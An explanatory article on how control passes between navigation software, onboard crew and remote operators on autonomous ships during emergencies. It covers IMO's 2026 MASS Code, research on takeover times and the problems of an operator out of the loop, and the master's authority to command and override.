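# Handover and override of control in emergencies on autonomous ships

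## How an autonomous ship is controlled, and by whom

On an autonomous ship, software does some of the work that officers and engineers have traditionally done, such as steering, keeping a lookout or running the engines. The formal term is maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO, 2026), the United Nations agency that writes the safety rules for international shipping, defines as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". The definition is in the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code), which the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted on 21 May 2026.

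Ships vary in how autonomous they are, and few sail with nobody aboard. More often, software, a crew and a control room ashore divide the work, and control passes between them during a voyage. These handovers are routine in normal conditions, but in an emergency someone who was doing something else may have to take over the ship within minutes, with some of its equipment broken.

### The holders of control

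Navigation software is the newest of the possible holders of control. It combines radar, camera images, satellite positions and charts, works out a course and speed, and sends orders to the rudder and engine. Machinery automation is much older. Ships have run for decades with nobody in the engine room at night because automatic controls start a standby generator when the load rises and stop an engine if its oil pressure falls. Such automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. In the Code's preamble, IMO reserves the term for ships with autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform.

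The people who can control the ship are remote operators and the onboard crew. A remote operator is a qualified person who runs some or all of the ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC) away from the ship. The onboard crew are the master, officers and operational staff on the ship. IMO classes a technician who comes aboard to mend a pump as a third party, not crew, together with pilots and the shore stations that direct traffic. A ship can therefore have people aboard, none of whom is meant to take control.

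Each holder reaches the rudder by a different route. The software works through the ship's own wiring. The crew use the consoles on the bridge and, if those fail, the local controls beside the machine. A remote operator's order travels over a satellite or radio link, then through the onboard network and into the same control system, so the operator depends on most of what the software depends on, and on the link as well. The link also limits what the operator can know, since everything on the operator's screens has come through a sensor and then through a channel with limited capacity and some delay. (The form that IMO has drawn up for certifying a ROC has an entry for bandwidth, delay, data integrity and reliability.)

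A remote operator may also be responsible for other ships. IMO allows one ROC to operate several MASS under a common plan for dividing the watches, provided each ship has its own document fixing the minimum crew. It also notes that if a centre's operators are approved for one ship, adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. This seems right, because an operator who can watch two ships in normal conditions may not be able to watch both when one is on fire.

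### Command and control

Control of an autonomous ship is the ability to make its systems act. IMO defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision, or carrying out that decision. The "agent" responsible can be a human or a computer system.

Different agents can carry out the four parts of control. For example, if another ship approaches from starboard, cameras and radar may detect it, and software may calculate that it will pass too close. A remote operator then decides to turn behind it, and the autopilot makes the turn. No single agent clearly has control in this case, so "taking over" could mean taking over only the decision, the steering, or, if the cameras have failed, the lookout.

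Command is legal authority over the ship and responsibility for it. The Code's list of definitions has no entry for the word, but IMO leaves no doubt that a person must hold it: every MASS should have a human master responsible for it, whatever the software is doing, with the means to intervene when necessary. The master need not be on board, as DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) points out in summarising the new rules. (DNV is a classification society, a body that checks ships against technical standards.)

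Conventional ships also separate command from control. A master who is asleep is still in command while a junior officer has control of the ship, but the master can be on the bridge within a minute or two of being called. The master of a MASS may be in an office in another country, and the ship may be under the control of a program, which nobody can question the way a master questions an officer.

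### One ship on one voyage

Three more terms describe where and when each holder may have control. An imaginary bulk carrier with a small crew, a master on board and a ROC ashore can illustrate them. IMO's certification papers include a form that sets out, for each phase of the voyage, which agent performs each function, which agent supervises it, and where both are. The form might look like this for two of the ship's functions:

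| Phase of voyage | Navigation | Supervision of navigation | Machinery | Supervision of machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Officer on the bridge | Master on board | Automation | Engineer on board |
| Coastal passage | Remote operator | Officer on the bridge | Automation | Engineer on board |
| Open ocean | Navigation software | Remote operator | Automation | Remote operator |
| Arrival | Officer on the bridge | Master on board | Automation | Engineer on board |

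The entries describe the ship's modes of operation, meaning whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. The procedures and criteria for changing modes belong in the Concept of Operations, a document that describes the ship and how its owner intends to use it.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a single system works as its designers intended. For the navigation software, these might be waves below five metres, visibility above two nautical miles and no more than six other ships within six miles. The system should be able to detect whether it is within those limits. The operational envelope (OE) describes what the whole ship can safely do. It includes the ODDs of all relevant systems, the sea areas, radio coverage, weather and the division of tasks between people and machines.

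If fog cuts visibility to half a mile on the third night at sea, the software is outside its ODD. The remote operator calls the duty officer, who goes up to the bridge and takes the watch. The ship is still inside its envelope, which allows for fog with an officer on the bridge. IMO calls this a degraded state and counts it as part of normal operation.

If the same ship has no crew aboard and loses its satellite link in the same fog, nobody can take control, because the lost link cuts off the remote operator. The ship has then left its operational envelope, even though the fog and the navigation software are unchanged. It should enter a fallback state, a condition that its designers have defined beforehand for that case. An operational envelope therefore depends partly on who is available to take control and how soon. In an emergency, this matters more than the limits on wind speed and wave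 height.

Press reports tend to classify whole ships instead. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes a range from automation with a crew on board, through remote control with or without a crew, to fully autonomous vessels. This is essentially the scale of four "degrees of autonomy" that IMO used in the review of its rules that it began in 2018. The adopted Code assigns modes of operation to functions. The older scale is awkward for the imaginary bulk carrier because the ship's place on it would change at least twice between one port and the next, and its engine room would often be at a different degree from its bridge.

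### The MASS Code and its timetable

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" throughout. The third of its three parts is goal-based, meaning that it sets out what a ship should achieve and leaves the designer to show how. For example, power production should be able to keep the ship in normal operation and in its fallback states, and to keep essential systems running in an emergency for the periods set by existing rules. The Code does not prescribe how many generators to use. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) describes the first two parts as prescriptive. All three parts use the level of safety that people expect of a conventional ship as their standard.

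The Code covers cargo ships under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, but excludes high-speed craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, though IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code supplements SOLAS and applies only where the state whose flag the ship flies finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It applies to individual functions, so a fully crewed ship with remotely operated engines can fall under it for the engines alone.

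A binding version is to follow. In its announcement of the adoption, IMO (2026) scheduled the mandatory code's development for 2028, its adoption for 1 July 2030 at the latest, and its entry into force for 1 January 2032. Several delegations told the Committee's working group that this timetable looked unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious and kept 2030 as its target for adoption, but said it might have to reconsider the date.

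An experience-building phase comes between the two codes, in which governments and companies apply the voluntary Code and report how it works, so that IMO can see what, if anything, needs to change. The Committee agreed in May 2026 to set up the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework, so in early December the phase still has no agreed rules. The Committee is due to take up the framework at its next session, where it will also have to specify a reporting template and a data repository. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

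Governments have already submitted competing proposals for the experience-building phase. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea proposed a three-stage plan modelled on the one for the treaty on ships' ballast water. One view in the May debate was that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. That concern has some basis, since DNV notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code without completing the phase. If drafting starts in 2028, the drafters will have perhaps a year or two of reports from a small fleet. Serious emergencies are rare on any ship, so those reports will probably describe many routine changes of mode but very few real takeovers during a fire or power loss.

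### Ships in 2026

The fleet is small. IMO describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with a growing number on trial.

Assisted navigation is the form of ship automation now in wide ordinary use. The officers remain on the bridge, and the software adds to what they can see and work out. The South Korean company Avikus makes one such system, which its parent group, HD Hyundai, installs as standard on the new ships it builds, as The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reported in June 2026.

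Japan has gone further with the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project, which is meant to prepare the technology, rules and working methods for commercial autonomous ships. The trials use four vessels and two ROCs. The project presumably has to work out how ships can share a shore team, since there are fewer centres than ships. Russia also has MASS under its flag, and reported to the May session on how it has used them.

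A third arrangement, the "conditional unmanned bridge", is still being studied. Avikus, HD Hyundai, the shipping company Polaris and the classification society ABS are considering it for an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes, a type of ship that spends much of its life in open ocean with little traffic. The bridge would be empty in those stretches, with the crew elsewhere on the ship. Polaris is to use its own operating data to decide when the bridge should be staffed, and its chief operating officer, DoHoon Kim, said it would take the crew's response times into account. Jaeho Kang, co-chief executive of Avikus, expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code. Kang has a product to sell, but his prediction is reasonable because the design keeps people on board to deal with whatever the software cannot, although the officer who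 has to take over may be at dinner or asleep.

### What a conventional crew does in an emergency

IMO developed its existing rules assuming that every ship has at least a minimum crew on board. Equipment lists leave out much of what that crew contributes when things go wrong.

Crew on board detect some problems with their own senses. An engineer on a round of the machinery smells hot oil, hears a generator labouring, or feels a new vibration through the deck. An officer who doubts the radar looks out of the window. Before anyone opens the door to a smoky compartment, someone holds the back of a hand near it to judge the heat inside.

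Crews also do emergency work by hand. In a fire they shut ventilation flaps and fuel valves, run out hoses, cool the steel from the next compartment and count heads to see who is missing. When the power fails, an engineer can start the emergency generator manually if it has not started automatically, and restore circuits breaker by breaker. Someone else can move the rudder from the local controls at the steering gear, following telephone orders from the bridge. Two people at the bow can release the anchor brake, which may be the only way left to stop the ship.

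The crew can also go and look at a fault in person, and this may be the hardest of their abilities to replace. A serious fault can set off dozens of alarms at once, some of them false and many of them consequences of a single cause. This already happens in engine control rooms on conventional ships, and DNV reports that IMO plans new standards by 2028 to keep operators from being overwhelmed by alarms in critical situations. An engineer on board who cannot make sense of the panel can walk to the machine, but a remote operator cannot. The designer of a MASS therefore has to consider each of the crew's physical tasks, even feeling a door for heat, and find a sensor, an actuator or a person still on the ship to do it.

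## Why people struggle to take over in an emergency

Designers can replace much of the crew's physical work with sensors and actuators, but they still rely on people for whatever the equipment cannot handle. In paragraph 8.7.2 of the MASS Code, IMO reasons that a ship operating without any human interaction has limitations, so the crew and remote operators responsible for a MASS should "always be able and prepared to take over" from its autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task".

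Taking over in an emergency is hard for people who may have only a minute or two to work out what is wrong. Researchers have studied parts of the problem in simulators and have asked ship masters about emergencies they remember. The studies are small, and none covers a real emergency on an autonomous ship.

### Out of the loop

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. An officer who is steering maintains this awareness by doing the job, because deciding how to avoid another ship requires looking at it. When software steers, the operator can usually look away for hours without anything going wrong. Human-factors researchers call the resulting loss of awareness the out-of-the-loop problem. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* describes how people's minds drift away from automation that works well, so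 that they need time to regain awareness when an alarm sounds.

On the imaginary bulk carrier's third night at sea, the software is navigating and one remote operator is supervising. The software nears its limits and alerts the operator, who now has to find out where the ship is, which of the six radar echoes matter, how each is moving, what the software has already done about them, whether the engine is available and how much water there is to starboard. An officer who had been steering would already know most of the answers. Each question is easy, but answering them all takes time, and a ship at 18 knots covers one and a half nautical miles in five minutes.

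Sometimes the operator gets no alert because the software is failing and has not detected it. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) treats this case separately because the cause of a missed takeover is different. Better alarms do not help here, so the operator has to notice the problem unprompted, on a screen that may look normal, after hours of watching it to no purpose.

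It is less clear how fast attention fades. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had people passively monitor a simulation for either 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. The length of the wait affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. This is mildly encouraging, but half an hour is a small part of a four-hour watch. People in an experiment also expect something to happen, while an operator on ocean passages might go weeks without an intervention.

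### Why operators get the hardest cases

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to, which tend to be the simpler ones, and leave the harder tasks to a person who no longer practises the simple ones.

Suppose that navigation software correctly handles 999 out of every 1,000 encounters with other ships, and a human operator has to take over in the remaining one. That encounter will be an unusual one, such as one with fog, a fishing fleet and a failed radar. If the manufacturer improves the software so that it fails only once in 10,000 encounters, the operator will be called a tenth as often. The remaining calls are likely to be the strangest ones, and the operator will have a tenth as much practice when they come.

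The event that makes the software fail often also impairs the equipment a person would need to take over. Ice on a camera housing blocks the view of both the software and the remote operator, and a fire in a cable run can disable the navigation computer, the video and the remote steering together.

Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, argue that an autonomous ship should at least be able to bring itself to a safe state. If it cannot, they reason, the situation is by definition one its engineers did not envisage, and the operator will have to handle it with controls built for other situations. The ship's systems might even work against the operator.

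"By definition" seems too strong. Engineers can foresee a failure and leave it to a person because automating the response would cost too much, and many takeovers will be as predictable as the one for fog. But the argument fits the emergencies that matter most, and some evidence suggests that even experts have trouble listing those in advance. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. None of the masters who had been called to a fire mentioned fire when asked for the usual reasons, and it came up only when they were asked about the most stressful call of their careers.

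The standard example of a bad handover is Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked all three of the aircraft's speed probes over the Atlantic. The automatic flight system lost its speed readings and returned control to the crew, with a relatively inexperienced junior pilot flying. The pilots could not make sense of their displays, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Porathe uses the accident as a warning to designers of ROCs. It is only one accident, and pilots have much less time to react than ship operators do. But the pilot was sitting at the controls and could feel the aircraft move, while an ROC operator cannot feel the ship move.

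### Fading skill

Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced officer who monitors automation for long enough may lose the skill to handle the ship manually. Porathe, following Bainbridge, points out that this officer needs more skill than usual when taking over, since a manual takeover normally means that something is wrong. Porathe offers no measurements of how many months or years it takes a deck officer to lose the feel of a large ship in heavy seas, and the question remains open.

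Researchers have not settled how much seafaring skill a remote operator needs. Veitch and colleagues compared navigators with video gamers and found that both groups had useful skills and neither did better. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, masters' experience had almost no correlation (−0.007) with the time they reported needing to reach the bridge and grasp the situation.

In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, Kato (2026) put 16 licensed Japanese officers, most of them captains, through collision-avoidance exercises in a simulated remote operations centre. The officers worked in pairs and afterwards rated a list of proposed competencies for remote operators. They considered every competency necessary and described a lack of time at sea as a risk. Kato concludes that the operator who makes the decisions may need more than five years at sea.

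The findings may not conflict, though seafarers have an obvious reason to value experience at sea and their view might be discounted for that. Quick reactions in a short simulated encounter probably depend little on years at sea, but judging how a loaded ship will turn in a swell, or whether a report from the engine room makes sense, probably depends on that experience a great deal. An emergency may call for this kind of judgment.

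If sea experience does matter, ROCs could struggle to find operators who have it once crewed ships become less common. Porathe recalls a similar shortage after steam had taken over from sail. Cadets still needed time under sail for their master's certificates, so a shipowner from Mariehamn in Finland crewed some of the last big sailing ships with apprentices who paid for their places.

### What gets lost on the way ashore

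Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on technology. An officer on the bridge knows without looking at a gauge that the engine has stopped, because the vibration stops too. A change in the rolling may be the first sign that the ship has swung beam-on to the waves. People notice such cues even when they are not paying attention, which makes the cues especially useful to someone who is out of the loop. An operator ashore notices a reading on a screen only if they happen to be looking at it.

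A team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) took a workstation for remote operators through seven rounds of design to create a sense of presence, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*. An operator who feels present may well understand an emergency more quickly, but that needs to be tested separately.

The link also adds delay, though on a good connection near the coast it is small. Bokern (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, found that a remote-control request took an average of about 0.28 seconds on 5G and 0.63 seconds on the older LTE standard. A ship at 18 knots moves about six metres in 0.63 seconds, which hardly matters for a large ship because its rudder takes much longer to have any effect. More worryingly, the connection failed altogether in the last of the five trials, when a second ROC client joined on LTE.

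Kato's participants also tried handling a ship with a longer communication delay of 30 seconds. At 18 knots, a ship travels almost 280 metres in that time. An operator who sees no response to a helm order may give a second one and then find that the ship has turned too far. The IMO says latency should be adequate for safe operation but gives no figure.

### Alarms and opaque software

Alarms are supposed to bring people back into the loop, and in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues they often failed to. In the 37 most stressful calls for which masters gave an assessment, they rated the handover from the junior officer and the messages from the bridge equipment as follows:

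| Source of information | Effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior officer | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Alarms and automatic messages | 18 | 8 | 11 |

These ratings are rough and rely on recollections of conventional bridges. The difference is large, however, because a junior officer can tell whoever takes over that the other ship is not answering the radio and seems about to turn, and can also answer questions. A person who takes over from software has only its messages to go on at first.

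Under IMO's principles for preventing floods of alarms, there should be no more than one alert for each situation where practicable, few high-priority alerts, and enough information in each alert for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action. These aims are sensible, but software can replace many alarms with one only if it can identify their common cause. It can do this for failures that its designers anticipated, but in an unforeseen failure the operator is likely to get every alarm separately.

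The software's decisions can be as hard to understand as its alarms. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) point out that the many interconnected parameters of neural networks make it difficult to understand or predict what a system will do. Their review of 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships also found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

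An operator may not know why the software has acted, and so whether to take over. If the ship suddenly turns to port, the software may have mistaken a buoy for a boat, or it may have detected an unlit fishing boat that the operator has not seen. Taking control is right in the first case but could cause a collision in the second. IMO says that software should be transparent and explainable in all its decisions, but the details it gives are largely about methods, data sources and documentation, and an operator with a minute to decide has no time to read documentation.

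### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is the time between the request to take control and the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget is the time between the same request and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. If the takeover time exceeds the budget, the takeover fails, however skilled the person is. If it is only slightly shorter, the person acts with little understanding of the situation.

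The most informative ship experiment on time pressure is the one by Veitch and colleagues. Each of their 32 participants first dealt with an event that the automation had detected and handed over, and then with one that they had to detect for themselves. The researchers varied five things:

| Factor | Conditions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Gamers or navigators | Neither group excelled |
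| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | 1 or 3 | Worse with 3 |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with less time |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse without it |

So 20 seconds is worse than 60, but 60 seconds may still not be enough. The experiment was also small for the number of factors it varied. Five factors with two conditions each make 32 combinations, and there were only 32 participants. The researchers could compare 16 people with 16 others on any one factor, but would have had very little data on how the factors interact.

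Cheng and colleagues ranked the influences on human error using data from an experiment in which participants took control of a simulated milliAmpere2, a research ferry, to avoid collisions. They then built a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each factor to each kind of human error with a probability. The time available mattered most, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator had advance warning. Boredom mattered only in combination with the time available, and experience had no significant effect. This study and the other one share researchers, and their five factors correspond closely, so they probably analysed the same experiment and are safer to count as one piece of evidence.

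A person who is away from the controls needs minutes to take over. Masters in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 for routine calls. These figures include the walk to the bridge, so they apply more directly to an officer in a cabin on a ship with an unmanned bridge than to a remote operator at a desk. They also come from memory, and masters probably underestimate how long they took.

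For their most stressful call, masters reported taking over in an average of 3.1 minutes, with 8.1 minutes available. But averages don't show the cases that end in accidents, and a master who needs 10 minutes will be too late in an emergency that allows eight. For people already in the control room, Wróbel and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that takeover takes around 20 seconds or more.

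### Why cars are a poor guide

Researchers have studied takeovers far more thoroughly in cars than on ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. One of them, an analysis of 520 takeover cases, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers on real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds.

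| Who takes over | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the seat (Liang and colleagues) | Request to first deliberate input | 2.72 seconds on average |
| Person in a ship's control room (studies cited by Wróbel and colleagues) | Request to safe takeover | About 20 seconds or more |
| Master called in an emergency (Wróbel and colleagues) | Call to readiness to decide | 2.9 minutes on average, 10 at most |

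The car figures should not be applied to ships. A driver is already in the seat, can see the road and can feel the car move. Braking is also a reasonable first response to many dangers on the road, so a quick input is often useful. Liang and colleagues count the takeover as complete once the driver has turned the wheel slightly or pressed the brake pedal by a tenth of its travel. A ship has no brakes, and a fast helm order in the wrong direction is worse than a slower, correct one. The time to a sound decision is therefore what matters on a ship, and it is harder to measure. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) accordingly treats standardised assessment procedures as a basis for research on remote operators.

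Some lessons from cars probably carry over to ships. A minority of people need much longer than average to take over, so a time limit based on the average will be too short for them. People also take over more slowly in heavier traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

The review also found that very long time budgets can backfire, because people may treat an early request as a false alarm. This could easily happen at sea. In Kato's exercises, the software raised an alert when another vessel was due to pass too close within 12 minutes, which is a long warning by the standards of the masters' survey. In busy water, the other ship will turn in many of these encounters and remove the danger, so an operator who has seen this happen often may not hurry to respond to the next alert.

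### One operator, several ships

The economic case for ROCs is better if one operator can supervise several ships. MUNIN, an early European project on unmanned ships, planned for up to six per operator. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a trial with five people used a scenario in which one captain was responsible for ten ferries. Operators have supervised fewer ships in practice so far. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reported that Massterly's operations centre had supervised three vessels at once for the first time, the container ship Yara Birkeland and two vessels of the grocery company ASKO.

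The main difficulty is that an operator who attends to one ship is out of the loop on all the others. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, supervising three vessels was enough to reduce performance. Operators can also make a new kind of mistake, sending a command to the wrong ship, which Cheng and colleagues include in a list of human errors compiled from earlier research.

A Japanese experiment had results that seem more favourable, but it tested only monitoring, not taking over. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, Murai (2026) recorded an experienced captain's eye movements and heart activity while the captain monitored replays of four vessels' voyages at once. The captain looked mostly at ships in congested waters, and mental workload stayed stable. However, a captain who sensibly concentrates on a ship in heavy traffic will be slow to notice smoke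 on one in open sea.

Several ships may need the same operator at once. As a rough illustration, suppose each ship needs its operator once a day, at random, for half an hour. While the operator is dealing with one ship, the chance that another will call is about 4% with three ships in all, 10% with six and 17% with ten. Real rates could be much lower, but it is optimistic to assume that calls are independent, because fog or a lost network link can affect several ships at once. The software is also most likely to need help in these conditions.

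IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator in its provisions on manning and alerts. It says that a workstation for several MASS should sort alerts by ship, and that an operator should be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. Transferring alerts helps only if someone is free at the other workstation, and that person starts out knowing less about the ship than the operator who passed them on.

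### Can anyone always be prepared?

Read literally, paragraph 8.7.2 describes a condition that no operator in these studies could meet. An officer asleep in a cabin is not prepared to take over, but may be three minutes later. An operator with three ships is less prepared than an operator with one. Nobody can promise a takeover "without risk to the outcome of the task" when performance depends so heavily on how much time the emergency leaves.

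A duty to stay alert does not give a supervisor of reliable software any work that depends on looking, which a conventional officer has. The wording could still be defended as an ideal, since nobody proposes to drop conventional officers' duty to keep a proper lookout at all times because their attention sometimes wanders. But IMO seems to recognise that a duty alone is not enough, since it says elsewhere in the Code that watchkeeping tasks should be designed to maintain attentiveness.

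Paragraph 8.7.4 supports a more workable reading of 8.7.2. It says that the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility. If the two paragraphs are read together, being prepared depends on how early the ship alerts the person, how far away that person is, what else they are doing and how good the information is. A designer can test all of these. However, the Code does not say how much time is ample, and a designer cannot choose how much time an emergency allows.

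In some emergencies, a human takeover cannot be the main safeguard. If a collision is 20 seconds away and the operator is looking at another ship, the software has to act. Porathe agrees and argues that designers should never ask a remote operator for a split-second decision.

### What might help

Porathe proposes a display that would open automatically with an alarm and brief the operator as quickly as possible. It would give an at-a-glance view of the situation, the software's assessment of it, and the software's planned action. The operator could choose from a short list of alternatives, and a timer would count down until the software carries out its own plan. The display is meant for decisions one to ten minutes ahead.

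This design always gives the ship a plan, so a slow operator does not leave it without control. But it relies on the software's diagnosis. If the software misses the problem, the display never opens, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the operator loses time on irrelevant information. Porathe developed the idea at a desk during the pandemic and did not test it on users. Veitch and colleagues' results on decision support favour the general approach but do not show that this particular display would work.

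Another possibility is to explain to officers what the software is doing. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares the software's chosen manoeuvre with one that an officer might have expected. The software scores every possible course and speed by adding up seven penalties, including those for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and departure from the planned route, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the system finds the penalty on which the chosen manoeuvre beats the alternative by the most and puts it into words. It might explain that slowing down would bring the ship closer to the other vessel than turning to starboard would.

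In a study by Jose and colleagues, four experienced officers each judged four traffic situations and decided whether to accept the software's proposal. Explanations helped them understand the purpose of the proposals, especially in encounters with several vessels, but could also add to their mental workload. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand or only in certain situations. They did not measure whether anyone reacted faster, and they assumed that the software knew the exact position of every other vessel. This assumption is a serious limitation for emergencies, because an explanation based on how the software scores its options cannot reveal a boat that its sensors have missed.

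Zhang and colleagues propose displays that estimate the operator's mental state and adjust the content and timing of their explanations to suit it. This might solve the workload problem, but it would also add another system that could be wrong at a critical moment.

A simpler remedy is to have another person give the briefing. The masters in the survey found junior officers much more helpful than alarms, and a ROC could reproduce that arrangement. Kato's exercises used a version of it, in which one operator kept watch and reported while a second made the decisions. The second operator can then be out of the loop for a while without much harm, as long as the first is still following the situation. However, a company that needs two people ashore for each ship saves little by moving them off the bridge.

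Limits on the number of ships per operator have the most direct experimental support, but the evidence does not show what the limit should be. In a single small experiment, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, but the experiment did not test two. A fixed limit would probably be too strict in mid-ocean and too loose in a harbour approach, so it makes more sense to vary the limit with the phase of the voyage. The case for a limit of one ship is strongest once an emergency has begun. IMO comes close to this when it says that "dedicated human operators" should be able to take control after an emergency alarm and keep it until the emergency is over. A ROC that follows this needs enough people on duty to take over the operator's other ships immediately.

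## Deciding who commands and who may override whom

Taking over in time does not help if two people then give contradictory orders or each waits for the other to act. A company therefore has to decide who commands its ship, and who may override whom, before it designs the alarms and controls.

On a conventional ship the master decides, and everyone on board knows who the master is and where to find them. IMO has kept the principle that the master decides for autonomous ships. It works well when the ship has a crew and fairly well when nobody is on board. Most difficulties arise when the master is ashore and a technician, firefighter or survivor is on the ship.

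### The master in existing law

Three provisions, all older than the MASS Code, define most of the master's position. One is article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which requires the state whose flag a ship flies to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of the ship. A flag state could hardly meet this duty by registering a ship with only a program in charge.

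SOLAS regulation V/34-1 bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company and any other person from preventing or restricting a decision that the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. For example, a charterer losing money on a delay cannot lawfully make the master sail on while the cargo is still smouldering.

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which governs how shipping companies manage safety, also requires the company to state in its procedures that the master has "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and pollution and may ask the company for help (paragraph 5.2). In practice, the master can depart from those procedures to keep the ship safe.

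None of these provisions explicitly requires the master to be on board. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records that one delegation argued in May 2024 that the ISM Code implies this requirement. (The group brought together IMO's committees on safety, law and shipping paperwork.) The drafters probably did assume that the master would be on board, since every master they knew worked on a ship, but that does not mean they intended to forbid other arrangements.

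### One master, on board or ashore

Chapter 14 of the MASS Code expands on IMO's rule that every MASS has a responsible human master, on board or at a remote operations centre (ROC). Several masters may serve during one voyage, but only one at a time. If there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too.

The master of the imaginary bulk carrier has to stay on board even in mid-ocean, because the crew are there. If the owner wanted to take the crew off outside a port and send the ship on with no one on board, a master ashore would have to take command as the last people left.

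IMO took some time to reach the on-board rule. In 2023 the joint working group agreed only that the master might not need to be on board, depending on the technology and whether anyone else was aboard. When the group met again in 2024, delegations discussed the case of a crewed ship that loses its link to a master ashore. One suggestion was to let a qualified person on board stand in as master until the link returned. Another view was that a certificate alone would not make someone fit to step in.

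The joint group left the matter to the Maritime Safety Committee. According to IMO slides on the drafting of the Code, the Committee decided that the master needs to be on board whenever other people are, so that the master can exercise overriding authority. The Committee reaffirmed this rule in May 2026 (Infomarine, *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*, 2026).

The rule avoids the problem of the stand-in by excluding the arrangement that causes it. But a company that keeps two engineers on board to look after the machinery must also keep a master there, and so loses much of what it hoped to save by commanding the ship from shore.

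The MASS Code requires that masters be able to intervene, but while the Code is voluntary, *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) goes too far in calling this "a hard condition, not a general aspiration". A flag state can, however, make it a condition of a ship's certificate. If the link to shore breaks, a remote master can no longer intervene but is still responsible for the ship. Nobody ashore can then control it, and the outcome depends on the fallback state that the designers chose beforehand.

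Working hours are another difficulty. A conventional master sleeps close to the bridge, but a master at a ROC goes home. The company can either change masters at the end of each shift or keep one master in command who is sometimes asleep at home. One view in the joint group was that frequent changes could make it hard for anyone to exercise a master's authority properly, even though ferry companies often work this way.

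IMO allows only one master per ship but does not prevent a master from commanding several ships. The joint group had raised this possibility, and a draft paper by the UK and co-sponsors, which the Council of the European Union circulated in 2025, raised it again. The adopted text seems to discourage it for emergencies, because paragraph 13.4.3 counts the master among the "dedicated human operators" who should be able to take control until an emergency is over. A master of two ships could not be dedicated to both if both caught fire, and if only one did, someone else would need to take command of the other.

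Paragraph 13.4.3 enables people to take control but does not require them to. The software can therefore keep steering while the crew fight a fire, which may be the best use of everyone's time. IMO also does not specify who decides that the emergency is over. The master is the obvious choice, and a company would do well to put this in writing, because a remote operator who switches the autonomous mode back on too early could undo the crew's work.

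### Tasks the master can pass on

The joint group agreed in 2024 that a master can delegate certain tasks and functions, but not the overriding responsibility and authority. For example, a master can let an officer steer around a fishing fleet but remains responsible for the result.

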